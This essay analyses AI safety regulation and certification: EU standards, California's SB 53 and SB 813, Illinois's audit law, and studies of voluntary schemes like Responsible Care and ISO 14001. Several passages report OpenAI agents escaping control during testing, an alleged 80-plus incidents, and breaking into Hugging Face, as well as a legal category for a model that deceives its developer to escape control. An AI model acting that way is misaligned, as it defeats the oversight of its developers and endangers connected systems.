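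Evidence can overturn the presumption, which applies only to what the standard covers. Suppose the maker of a hiring tool follows EN 18286, the quality management standard, and a national authority investigates a complaint. The authority presumes that the company's quality management system is adequate unless it finds evidence otherwise, such as a serious incident that staff knew about but never reported. It can also investigate whether the tool discriminates, because EN 18286 covers how the company organises its work, not how the tool treats applicants.

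Harmonised standards also affect who assesses some biometric systems, such as those that identify people from a distance. Under Article 43 of the EU AI Act, a provider that has applied the relevant standards in full may assess its own system. Otherwise, it must use a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has authorised to do assessments. Providers of most other high-risk systems, including hiring tools, assess their own systems whether or not they follow the standards.

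The presumption hasn't yet mattered in a dispute, since the EU postponed the rules for high-risk systems. So far it has mainly affected companies' plans, because they now know one way to comply that authorities will have to accept.

### The code of practice for general-purpose models

Article 40 also covers general-purpose models, but no harmonised standards exist for them. Developers of these models can instead use a code of practice, which independent experts wrote and the Commission published in July 2025. Its chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to the most capable models, which the Act classifies as posing "systemic risk".

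The code has less legal weight than a harmonised standard. Under the Act, a developer can rely on the code to demonstrate compliance until a standard is published, but the Commission doesn't have to presume that a developer who follows the code complies. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the code, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. The Act still applies to Meta, which has to convince the Commission by some other means that it complies.

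Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and order a developer to restrict the model or take it off the market. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission takes a developer's commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine, so a signatory may pay less than a company that did not sign.

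No voluntary scheme has a sanction this strong. But the safety chapter leaves each developer to define its own risk tiers and explain why the remaining risk is acceptable. The Commission can challenge weak justifications, and how often it does so will largely determine whether the code requires more than documentation.

### California's SB 53 and the developer's own promises

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It requires large frontier developers to publish a frontier AI framework and follow it, and forbids them to make materially false statements about whether they are following it. The law covers companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. A violation can cost up to $1 million, and the state's attorney general enforces the law, according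 to the law firm O'Melveny.

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how to implement SB 53, explains that governments may lock in rules that don't work if they act too early, and may leave people exposed to serious risks if they wait. SB 53 therefore lets developers design their own safety practices, requires them to disclose the evidence, and gives public bodies a role in verifying it. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from AEI, a think tank that usually favours light regulation, also calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for detailed rules.

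The law can turn a developer's voluntary promise into a legal duty. If a developer's framework promises that outside biologists will test every new model, releasing one without those tests is a violation, but a developer whose framework doesn't mention outside biologists can release models without them.

The drawback is that precise promises now carry more legal risk than vague ones. A developer can also change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. In February 2026, the month after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause training, which the law did not require it to keep.

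That same month, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, made the first public accusation. It alleged that OpenAI had released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI disputed this, saying the safeguards applied only to models that could also work autonomously for long periods. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, told Fortune (2026) that a violation would be "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets is". The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

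The dispute shows a difficulty with this kind of law, because OpenAI itself wrote the sentence it was accused of breaking and was responsible for any ambiguity in it. A court might interpret an unclear promise against the company that drafted it, but no court seems to have ruled on this, and California does not appear to have fined anyone under SB 53 yet.

### The incident that SB 53 didn't cover

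SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The California State Assembly's analysis of the bill gives the deadline as 15 days, or 24 hours if the threat is imminent.

California concluded that the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents at the AI platform Hugging Face didn't meet the state's reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026) in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. The law's definition of a reportable incident helps explain why. Three of its four categories require death, injury or catastrophic harm, which the law defines as more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt or more than $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control, but only if the episode shows a materially greater risk of catastrophic harm.

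Legislators presumably set a high threshold for reporting to spare officials a flood of minor reports. But near misses are often the most useful incidents to report, because people can learn from them before anyone gets hurt. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Pho that Governor Gavin Newsom had made a mistake in vetoing Wiener's earlier, broader bill, SB 1047. That bill would have required developers to report a model that acted on its own in ways no user had requested, if this increased the risk of critical harm. It would also have required yearly outside audits.

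Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 after the break-in.

### What California's suit against OpenAI rests on

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the break-in. The caption of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the Unfair Competition Law and the state's public nuisance law. Both are much older than SB 53, which the suit doesn't rest on.

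The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta alleges that OpenAI repeatedly assured the public that it tested dangerous models in secure environments under constant oversight, but ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. He also alleges that the company broke its internal policies. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint alleges that OpenAI lost control of agents during testing in more than 80 incidents and had publicly disclosed only 27 of them.

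A public nuisance is an interference with rights that a whole community shares. California counties used the same idea against companies that had promoted lead paint for homes, and the companies agreed in 2019 to pay $305 million. Bonta argues that OpenAI's experiments endanger anyone whose computer is connected to the internet.

Violating SB 53 could in principle support a claim under the Unfair Competition Law, which counts violations of other statutes as "unlawful" practices. Bonta's main allegations don't depend on such a violation, because he can argue that OpenAI misled people about its safeguards whether or not SB 53 required the company to report the break-in.

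The older laws also offer remedies that SB 53 lacks. Bonta wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits it made from them. The penalty is $2,500 per violation for each of the two defendants, so the total depends on what the court counts as a violation. Together, the two would owe $400,000 if it counted 80 incidents and $5 billion if it counted a million misled users. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh, at $1,250 for each of roughly 240,000 violations of this law and a related one on false advertising.

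OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit singled the company out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified (Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). That may be true, but it is a weak defence to a claim about what OpenAI told the public. It is a better argument against making rules through lawsuits, because a court order would bind only OpenAI, and neither statute specifies how secure a competitor's test environment has to be.

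Consumer-protection law also gives companies a reason to stay silent about their safeguards, since they can't mislead anyone about safeguards they never describe. SB 53 creates the same incentive to some extent, but it at least requires large developers to publish something.

### Mandatory audits in Illinois

Illinois has gone further than California by requiring audits. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), the act made Illinois the first state to require frontier developers to hire independent auditors. The law takes effect in January 2027, but the audits start a year later (Latham & Watkins, 2026).

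The details below come from the engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the official text before the governor signed it.

- **Who is covered.** As in California, the audit duty falls on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, including affiliates, that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations.
- **When audits start.** A developer must hire an auditor every year from 1 January 2028, or from 90 days after it first meets the definition if that is later.
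- **Who may do them.** The auditor needs demonstrated competence and access to people with technical expertise in frontier AI safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay the auditor, but not make the fee depend on the result.
- **What the auditor sees.** The auditor gets all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of the developer's public documents. The developer may insist that the auditor reads them on its premises and takes no copies.
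- **What the auditor must report.** The report has to describe whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the law's section on frameworks, and explain any material deviations. It must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior people responsible have enough authority.
- **What the public sees.** Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It may remove trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but should describe what kind of material it removed and why.
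- **The penalties.** A first violation costs up to $1 million and later ones up to $3 million each. Only the attorney general can sue.

DLA Piper (2026) likewise describes the audit as checking compliance with the part of the law on frameworks. As with ISO/IEC 42001, the auditor doesn't have to judge whether the developer's own risk limits are strict enough.

Even so, the audit closes one of the gaps in the White House accord. A developer that breaks its own framework violates the Illinois law, so the attorney general can use a critical audit report as a starting point for enforcement. The developer doesn't have to follow the auditor's recommendations, but leaving a documented violation uncorrected until the next audit would be risky.

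The attorney general may not see the full report, however, because the bill gives the state a right only to a version redacted by the developer. An investigator could probably subpoena the rest, but would first need to suspect that the missing passages mattered.

The developer also chooses and pays the auditor, as factories did in Gujarat before the experiment. The ban on result-based fees removes the most obvious form of pressure, but an auditor may still worry about losing next year's contract, and the bill doesn't provide for back-checks. Illinois could add them with little new legislation, for example by having its own experts repeat part of one audit each year.

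The size of the penalties is another weakness, as a comparison with Europe makes clear:

| | EU AI Act, general-purpose models | California SB 53 | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the developer must follow | The Act's duties, through the code of practice or another adequate method | Its own published framework | Its own published framework |
| Outside check | The Commission can evaluate the model | No compulsory audit | Yearly audit from 2028 |
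| Who enforces | The Commission | State attorney general | State attorney general |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per violation |
| Maximum for one first violation by a company with turnover of 20 billion (euros or dollars) | €600 million | $1 million | $1 million |

A frontier developer can spend far more than $1 million on a single training run, so it might decide that ignoring an audit finding is cheaper than fixing the problem. Fines for several violations would add up, and bad publicity could cost more than the fines. But if a safeguard would delay a major product by a month, the American penalties alone are unlikely to persuade the developer to adopt it.

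SB 315 also has a provision that could give government guidance legal force. The state may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document that is at least as strict as the Illinois rules on incident reports and audits. A developer can then choose to comply with that document instead, and violates Illinois law if it fails to meet the document's standards. No existing federal guidance seems to qualify, but if NIST published a suitable document, it would be binding on companies that opted for it.

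DLA Piper sees the laws of California, New York and Illinois as an emerging national standard for transparency, while Levi and colleagues call them a patchwork. Both descriptions are fair, because the core duties are similar enough for one framework to satisfy all three states, but only Illinois will have an auditor check whether the developer follows it.

### SB 813 and the protection that disappeared

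California will officially recognise organisations that can do audits well, though it doesn't require audits. SB 813 became law on 9 September 2026. It gives the state's Government Operations Agency until January 2028 to write criteria for designating independent verification organizations (IVOs), according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), which reproduces the act.

An IVO will have to show that it has the technical expertise to assess AI risks, manages conflicts of interest and is independent of the companies it assesses. It may charge these companies market rates. The agency must write procedures for suspending or removing an IVO that misrepresents its findings, loses its independence or has poor cybersecurity. The state would therefore accredit IVOs, as bodies such as UKAS accredit the organizations that issue ISO certificates.

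The original AI plan in SB 813 offered developers much more. To see how the legal effect of a certificate changed, suppose an invented company, Tarnbrook, sells its patient-summary tool in California. A summary leaves out a drug the patient takes, a doctor prescribes another that reacts badly with it, and the patient sues.

1. **An affirmative defence.** In the first AI version of the bill, private organisations would have certified models and applications. If Tarnbrook's tool had a certificate when the patient was hurt, Tarnbrook could have used that as a complete defence, even if the tool had caused the injury.
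2. **A rebuttable presumption.** In the next version, the court would have presumed that Tarnbrook took reasonable care. The patient could still have won, but only with evidence to overcome the presumption, such as emails showing that engineers knew about the omissions.
3. **No protection.** Later versions created IVOs and removed the presumption, so a certificate would have had no special status in the patient's case.
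4. **Relevant evidence.** Under the enacted law, the fact that Tarnbrook had an audit under a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The jury can hear about the audit and decide how much it matters.

The audit also became narrower. An earlier version defined it as an assessment of whether a system met minimum requirements for safety, efficacy, reliability or security. The enacted version covers the "internal controls, processes, or systems" that a company needs to comply with state law. That is closer to an ISO/IEC 42001 audit than to a test of the model, and a jury has good reason to give it less weight when deciding whether a particular summary was safe.

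Evidence of an audit can also help the patient's case. If the auditor warned Tarnbrook about missing drugs and the company did nothing, the audit report would be among the most damaging documents against it at trial.

Some intermediate versions of SB 813 would have taken effect only if the legislature also passed AB 1405, a companion bill under which AI auditors would enrol with the state and the public could report their misconduct. The enacted version has no such condition. A register can list AI auditors for buyers and exclude people with a record of misconduct, while designation as an IVO is meant to show that an auditor is good at the work. Neither bill requires developers to hire an auditor, and SB 813 explicitly rules out such a requirement.

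### Should following a standard protect a company in court?

The first two versions of SB 813 that dealt with AI contained a safe harbour, which is legal protection for a company that can show it followed a named standard or passed an audit. Whether a safe harbour makes AI safer depends heavily on what the standard requires.

Suppose a developer could spend $2 million on a fix that reduces the chance of a $100 million accident from 5% to 1%. The fix is worth it to society because it cuts the expected harm by $4 million, from $5 million to $1 million. But victims often can't prove that a developer was careless. If they would win only 45% of the time, the fix saves the developer $1.8 million in expected damages (45% of $4 million). That is less than the fix costs, so the developer doesn't make it.

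With a safe harbour that requires the fix, the developer now pays for it, because doing so lets it escape all liability and saves it $2.25 million (45% of $5 million). If the standard omits the fix, a certified developer gains nothing by making the accident less likely, so it will skip the fix even if victims would otherwise have won every case.

Supporters of safe harbours have other good arguments. Companies would be more willing to document their weaknesses if they had less to fear from lawsuits. The law would also become more predictable. A jury new to AI safety may blame a careful company for an accident nobody could have foreseen, or excuse a careless one because it has a better lawyer. A small developer can budget for an audit much more easily than for an unlimited claim.

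Opponents can reply that a safe harbour would give companies that fall short of the standard a much stronger reason than they already have to look for a lenient auditor, since a certificate would protect them from lawsuits. Lawsuits also let lawyers demand internal documents that no auditor asked to see. If certified companies could have such cases thrown out early, the people who write the standard might never learn what it missed.

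In August 2025, OpenAI urged California to treat developers as complying with state rules if they had signed the EU code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. The Substack writer nomadsvagabonds, in *The Safe Harbor Trap*, objects that the code is a voluntary commitment, not the law. California would have given up enforcement powers that the EU kept, and accepted a code that makes publication largely optional in place of a law that requires it. The objection is sound, because a European signatory that breaks the code remains subject to the AI Act, while under OpenAI's proposal a signature might have been enough in California.

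I think California was right to settle for the wording "relevant to, but not conclusive of". No independent verification organization exists yet, so nobody knows how strict they will be, and a legislature can strengthen the protection later if audits prove to predict which systems cause harm. The weaker protection does give developers less reason to volunteer for an audit.

### A defence tied to NIST's framework in Texas

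Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, includes a safe harbour. The Act prohibits a short list of practices, such as developing AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully or to encourage people to harm themselves. A company can avoid liability if it discovers a violation through an internal review and substantially complies with NIST's generative AI supplement or another recognised framework.

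A company that complies with NIST's advice qualifies for the defence only if it also found the violation. This is sensible, because it rewards companies for looking for problems, the part of the feedback loop they are most tempted to neglect. A company can also qualify if its testing, including red-teaming, reveals the violation.

The Texas law refers to the most recent version of NIST's document, so NIST can change the legal defence by revising the document, without a vote in Congress or the Texas legislature. This keeps the law up to date, but it also means that political edits to the guidance, such as those the White House ordered in 2025, could affect what a company must do to defend itself in court. "Substantially complies" is also hard to interpret, because the supplement only suggests actions.

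### Enforcement by customers and insurers

A buyer can turn any standard into an obligation by writing it into a contract, and governments are very large buyers. In July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, which says that when federal agencies buy large language models, their contracts must require the models to follow two "unbiased AI principles", truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. If a vendor breaks these terms and doesn't fix the problem within a reasonable time, the agency can end the contract and charge the vendor the cost of removing the model.

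The sanction is clear, and the agency can apply it without proving a crime or waiting for an accident, but the goal is much vaguer. Two officials could easily disagree about whether an answer on immigration is neutral, and a vendor that fears losing a contract may adjust its model to suit whoever is in office. Procurement enforces what the buyer wants, which may have little to do with safety, and it gives the government no leverage over a developer that doesn't need its business.

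Insurers can enforce a standard by refusing to pay. In 2022 the insurer Travelers asked a federal court to cancel the cyber insurance of International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer that had suffered a ransomware attack. The manufacturer had stated in its application that it used multi-factor authentication, which requires proof of identity besides a password. Travelers alleged that the manufacturer protected only its firewall this way. The two sides agreed to cancel the policy, and the manufacturer lost its cover for the attack.

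An AI company that falsely claims to follow AIUC-1 or ISO/IEC 42001 when it applies for insurance could face the same treatment. The insurer has its own reason to investigate before it pays, so a regulator doesn't have to notice the false claim. But insurers usually check after the damage has happened, and they do little to prevent it if they don't also investigate applicants before insuring them.

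Insurers can also refuse to cover AI. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that let insurers exclude harm caused by generative AI from general liability policies. A company whose policy contains such a clause has a reason to seek specialised cover, and the insurer selling it can demand a certificate. This pressure works on a small company that can't afford a large claim. But a frontier developer with billions in the bank can go without insurance, and neither SB 53 nor SB 315 requires it to buy any.

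## Whether certification changes what companies do

Laws and contracts that rely on audits are based on the assumption that audits make companies behave better. Comparing certified and uncertified companies isn't enough to test this, because careful companies may be more willing to apply, a problem economists call *selection*. Selection can also bias the comparison in the opposite direction, when companies with a bad record seek a certificate to improve their image.

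A certificate that only careful companies obtain helps buyers identify them, even if the companies changed nothing to get it. It does less for the public, because careless companies won't change unless they lose customers. A scheme that attracts careless companies and improves them a little makes the public somewhat safer, but it misleads buyers who take the certificate as a sign of quality.

### How to tell improvement from selection

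Suppose certified AI developers have four serious incidents a year on average and uncertified ones have eight. To interpret this gap, we need to know what happened before anyone had a certificate. If the first group had five incidents a year then and the second had nine, both groups improved by one, and the certificate seems to have added nothing. If the first group had eight and the second nine, the certified developers improved by four and the others by only one. That leaves a reduction of three that the certificate may have caused:

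effect = (certified after − certified before) − (uncertified after − uncertified before) = (4 − 8) − (8 − 9) = −3

This method, called *difference in differences*, assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the certificate. The assumption fails if, for example, a developer hires a strict new head of safety who both applies for the certificate and fixes the problems.

Random assignment would solve this, and the Gujarat experiment used it to compare two sets of rules for auditors. But companies usually choose whether to seek a certificate. Researchers then look for an outside event, such as a change in the scheme's rules, or for an *instrumental variable*, which influences whether companies join but doesn't otherwise affect their conduct. Distance to the nearest certification body might be one, though it is often hard to be sure that a variable has no other effect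 on conduct.

### Responsible Care in the American chemical industry

The best-known study of a voluntary scheme examines Responsible Care, which the main American chemical trade association created in 1989, five years after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. The association required its members to adopt six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes required companies to keep reducing waste but didn't specify by how much. A board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Companies graded their own progress, and the association had never expelled one for falling short.

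In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox compared members with non-members using the toxic emissions that American plants must report to the government. The data covered 3,606 plants and about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. They then measured how far each plant's emissions were above or below their estimate of what was normal for its size and part of the industry.

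Members of Responsible Care were dirtier than comparable firms when the scheme began, and afterwards they improved more slowly. The difference was 0.045 points a year on a scale where the standard deviation between firms was 0.8. It was not statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each firm only with its own past, but that test is weak because it depends on the few firms that joined or left after 1990. The study therefore gives no sign that the scheme reduced pollution, and only weak evidence that it slowed progress.

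After 1990, the yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members and by less than two among members. The industry could easily have concluded from its own figures that the scheme was working, since total toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period. King and Lenox suggest that the scheme may have shifted critics' attention to non-members. They also acknowledge that members may have looked dirtier partly because they reported their emissions more fully.

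Responsible Care may have done more to prevent accidents. Economists who studied 2,963 plants between 1988 and 2001 estimated that membership prevented between 0.7 and 3 accidents per 100 plants each year, depending on the method. Using similar data, they estimated that membership raised toxic pollution by about 16%. One plausible explanation is that members share safety advice and use it when it saves them money. An explosion destroys the company's own plant, while its neighbours bear much of the harm from its emissions.

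### What happened when outside checks became compulsory

The association responded to the criticism. Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reported that the association had replaced the codes with a management system and added a security programme with third-party verification. From 2005, every member needed third-party certification.

This change made a good test because it affected members but not their competitors. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, compared 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found no statistically discernible effect on emissions. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, a working paper on 1,460 plants, found no significant effect on accidents. Certification may have had effects too small to detect, but studies of this size would probably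 have detected a large change in members' conduct.

The association, now called the American Chemistry Council, still promotes the scheme with figures on its members' progress. Its *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers 2024* (2024) reports that nearly 1,200 facilities undergo third-party audits and that members' emissions of sulphur oxides have fallen by 45% since 2017. Emissions of hazardous air pollutants rose by 2%, while the number of facilities reporting them rose by 14%. Without the same figures for non-members, these numbers don't show what the audits achieved.

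### ISO 14001 and pollution

ISO 14001, the international standard for environmental management systems, is the older standard most similar to ISO/IEC 42001. Both standards require a company to set its own objectives, assign responsibilities and correct problems, but neither fixes a level of performance. The evidence on ISO 14001 is more encouraging. In *Covenants with weak swords*, Potoski and Prakash (2005) studied more than 3,000 American facilities that the Clean Air Act regulates as major sources of pollution. Certified facilities reduced their emissions more than uncertified ones, even after the researchers controlled for past emissions and for the decision to seek certification.

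In a companion study from the same year, *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, Potoski and Prakash measured how much time 3,709 facilities, 151 of them certified, spent in breach of air pollution law. They estimated that certification reduced this time by about 25 days a year.

The simple averages are much closer together. Certified facilities were in breach 11.4% of the time and the others 12.5%, a difference of about four days a year. The rest of the estimated effect comes from a statistical model of who joins. Facilities with middling records were more likely to join than those that always or never complied, and frequent inspections also made joining more likely. According to the model, the certified facilities would have done worse than average without the certificate.

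The inference is reasonable, but it depends on assumptions that are hard to check. Potoski and Prakash used a facility's past emissions as their instrumental variable. They argued that emissions affect legal compliance only by making certification more attractive, because clean-air rules mostly govern equipment and reporting rather than the amount a plant emits. They report that their result doesn't depend on this choice of variable, but a reader who doubts the model has only a difference of four days as evidence.

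Later research hasn't settled the matter. *ISO 14001, EMAS and environmental performance* (Erauskin‐Tolosa, Zubeltzu‐Jaka and colleagues, 2020), a statistical synthesis of earlier studies, describes their findings as "scattered and inconclusive". Many studies rely on questionnaires that managers fill in about their own companies. Reviewers who examined 94 papers on ISO 14001 warned that the papers' similar methods tended to produce predictable and optimistic results. Facilities also vary greatly in how seriously they implement the standard, so an average effect may combine facilities that changed a lot with others that mostly produced paperwork.

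### Privacy seals that attracted the wrong websites

Certification can also attract the companies that buyers most want to avoid. In the 2000s many websites displayed a seal from TRUSTe, a private organisation that certified their privacy practices. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, checked about half a million popular sites using data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose automated systems signed up for email lists and installed downloads to see what happened. Edelman disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

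| Sites | Number rated | Untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|
| With a TRUSTe seal | 924 | 5.4% |
| Without a TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 2.5% |
| With a BBBOnLine privacy seal | 287 | 1.0% |
| Without a BBBOnLine privacy seal | 529,094 | 2.5% |

By these counts, an untrustworthy site was about 2.2 times as likely as a trustworthy one to have a TRUSTe seal. A rational visitor should therefore have trusted a site slightly less after seeing the seal. The result held when Edelman compared only sites with downloads or sign-up forms, which have more ways to fail the tests.

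TRUSTe charged sites up to $7,999 a year and relied mainly on sites' self-assessments and user complaints. It had revoked only two certificates in ten years. It had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and concluded that none required a site to change anything. The share of certified sites that were untrustworthy also seems to have grown as the scheme expanded. None of the 28 sites certified in January 1998 was untrustworthy by SiteAdvisor's later ratings, compared with 3.4% of the 1,554 certified in January 2006.

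TRUSTe (2006) replied that 12% of applicants failed and that every certified site had to make changes first. Both claims are compatible with Edelman's findings. A site that sent its users 500 emails a week might have had to rewrite its privacy policy to be certified, and still have been worse than average. Edelman's comparison shows which sites held the seal, but not how they would have behaved without it. SiteAdvisor also tested for things that TRUSTe's rules allowed, such as sending large amounts of email. But users took the seal as a general sign of good conduct, so even a site that followed the rules could mislead them.

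The Federal Trade Commission endorsed privacy seals for websites in 1999 as an alternative to regulation. In 2014 it accused TRUSTe, a company that issued them, of skipping more than 1,000 of the yearly reviews it had promised, and TRUSTe paid $200,000 to settle.

BBBOnLine, a rival scheme that evaluated applicants in more detail, appears to have done better. Only three of its 287 sites failed, though with so few failures the difference could be chance. It had issued only 631 certificates and had a backlog of applicants, and it later closed the privacy scheme to new applicants. The stricter evaluation may have made the seal more informative, but it didn't help BBBOnLine dominate the market.

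### Why some schemes work better than others

Potoski and Prakash thought that ISO 14001 worked better than Responsible Care because outside auditors discouraged companies from cheating. That explanation looks weaker now that Responsible Care has added outside certification without a detectable improvement. The government regulated the plants in both schemes, so environmental law can't fully explain the difference either. But Potoski and Prakash warn against assuming that ISO 14001 would still work if that law were weaker.

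The pattern is clearer among schemes that pass bad findings to someone who can punish the company. After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, American operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another's plants. King and Lenox report that the institute twice passed its assessment to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which in one case ordered a shutdown. They cite research by Joseph Rees, who called the Commission a "regulatory gorilla in the closet" and judged the institute highly successful. Rees also noted that the industry had few companies and that regulation limited competition between them.

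| Scheme | Who checks | What can follow failure | Evidence on conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care before 2005 | The company | Expulsion, which the association had never used by 2000 | No faster cuts in pollution; probably fewer accidents |
| Responsible Care from 2005 | A third party | Loss of certification or membership | No detectable change in emissions or accidents |
| ISO 14001 | A third party | Loss of the certificate | Larger cuts in emissions in one major study; mixed results overall |
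| TRUSTe's seal | Mostly the website itself | Revocation, twice in ten years | Certified sites less trustworthy; effect on each site unknown |
| Nuclear power institute | Inspectors from the industry | Referral to a regulator that can close the plant | Lower accident risk, in Rees's judgement |

Compulsory rules can also make the goals companies set for themselves more effective. In the 1990s, 14 American states required factories to review their use of toxic chemicals and write their own plans for reducing the risks. *Are management-based regulations effective?* compared about 31,000 plants in states with and without such laws and found a measurable improvement in the states that had them. The factories still chose their targets, as they do under ISO 14001, but careless ones couldn't opt out of planning. Because planning was compulsory, the result is less likely to reflect differences between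 companies that would volunteer and those that wouldn't, although states with more active environmental agencies may have been more likely to pass these laws.

In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King writes that effective programmes tend to face pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation, to evaluate members impartially, often through third parties, and to have a way to revise their rules. King and Lenox add that the people who impose sanctions need to be "informed outsiders", because a trade association has the information but is reluctant to punish its own members, while most outsiders lack the information. The White House accord has an auditor who may become well informed, but no outsider who can impose sanctions.

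### New York City's audits of hiring tools

New York City has made some AI audits compulsory. Under Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, an employer may not use certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has tested them for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. Penalties start at $500 and rise to $1,500 for later violations.

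The auditor calculates an *impact ratio*, which is the selection rate for one group divided by the rate for the group the tool selects most often. If a tool selects 50% of men and 20% of women, the ratio for women is 0.4. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish that figure and keep using the tool, although a rejected applicant might cite the figure in a lawsuit under other laws.

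In 2024, researchers led by Lucas Wright of Cornell University published a study in which 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other 373 employers may not have broken the law, because it applies only when a tool substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. Someone looking at a website with no audit can't tell whether the employer is breaking the law, has decided it isn't covered, or doesn't use such a tool. Wright and colleagues called this "null compliance".

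Selection can distort the results of even a compulsory scheme. An employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.4 has a strong reason to conclude that a human makes the real decision and that the tool therefore needs no audit. The published audits may then come mostly from employers with good results, so a high average ratio among them would not show that the law had made hiring fairer.

The city did little to find the missing audits. In December 2025 the state comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published a review of enforcement by the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection. The department had received only two complaints in two years. Three quarters of the test calls that the comptroller's staff made to the city's helpline about the law did not reach the right place. The department had examined 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least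 17 possible cases at the same companies.

The department accepted most of the comptroller's recommendations, and the law stayed in force, so enforcement may improve. But complaints are a poor way to detect this kind of violation, because rejected applicants rarely know that an algorithm was involved. Illinois's new law partly avoids the problem of scope by using revenue and computing power to determine which developers need an audit. Officials can establish these much more easily than how far a recruiter relied on a score.

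### Do labels make people trust AI?

Certification can also influence companies through their customers, if people prefer certified AI. The evidence that they do is mixed. In 2023 Nicolas Scharowski and colleagues interviewed 12 people and surveyed 302 about a certification label for AI. Participants reported that they would trust labelled systems more and be more willing to use them, both for low-stakes tasks such as music recommendation and for high-stakes ones such as medical diagnosis. In 2024 Magdalena Wischnewski and colleagues found that seals generally did not affect trust, except among people who trusted the institution that issued them.

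There is room for a trusted institution. Papakonstantinou and colleagues cite a 2025 Pew survey in which most Americans (59%) and most AI experts (55%) had little or no confidence that companies would act responsibly with AI. But survey answers about a label may not predict which product people buy, especially if the uncertified product is cheaper or their employer has already chosen it.

More trust is an improvement only if the labelled systems deserve it. A label that raises trust equally in good and bad systems gives developers a reason to get the label, but not to build a better system. Edelman considered why worthless website seals persist. One explanation is that users learn slowly, so the good reputation of the first certified sites attracts worse sites, which can profit from it for years. An AI label that started with famous, careful companies could likewise attract worse ones if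 its issuer later lowered its standards.

A better experiment would show participants good and bad systems, some labeled by a strict certifier and some by a lenient one. If people relied on both labels equally, the strict certifier would have little commercial advantage.

### From thousands of factories to a few AI developers

ISO/IEC 42001 came out in December 2023, so even the first companies certified under it have a short record since certification, while King and Lenox had ten years of data. A larger obstacle is measuring conduct, which King and Lenox could do only because the law made factories report their emissions in a common format. They warn that a similar study would be almost impossible in many other industries.

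According to Papakonstantinou and colleagues, the United States currently has no standardised, mandatory channel for reporting AI failures comparable to those in aviation, and the voluntary AI Incident Database lacks the authority and coverage to replace one. If certified developers reported more incidents than others, researchers couldn't tell whether their systems were more dangerous or they were more honest in reporting. King and Lenox faced the same doubt about emissions, even though companies had to report them.

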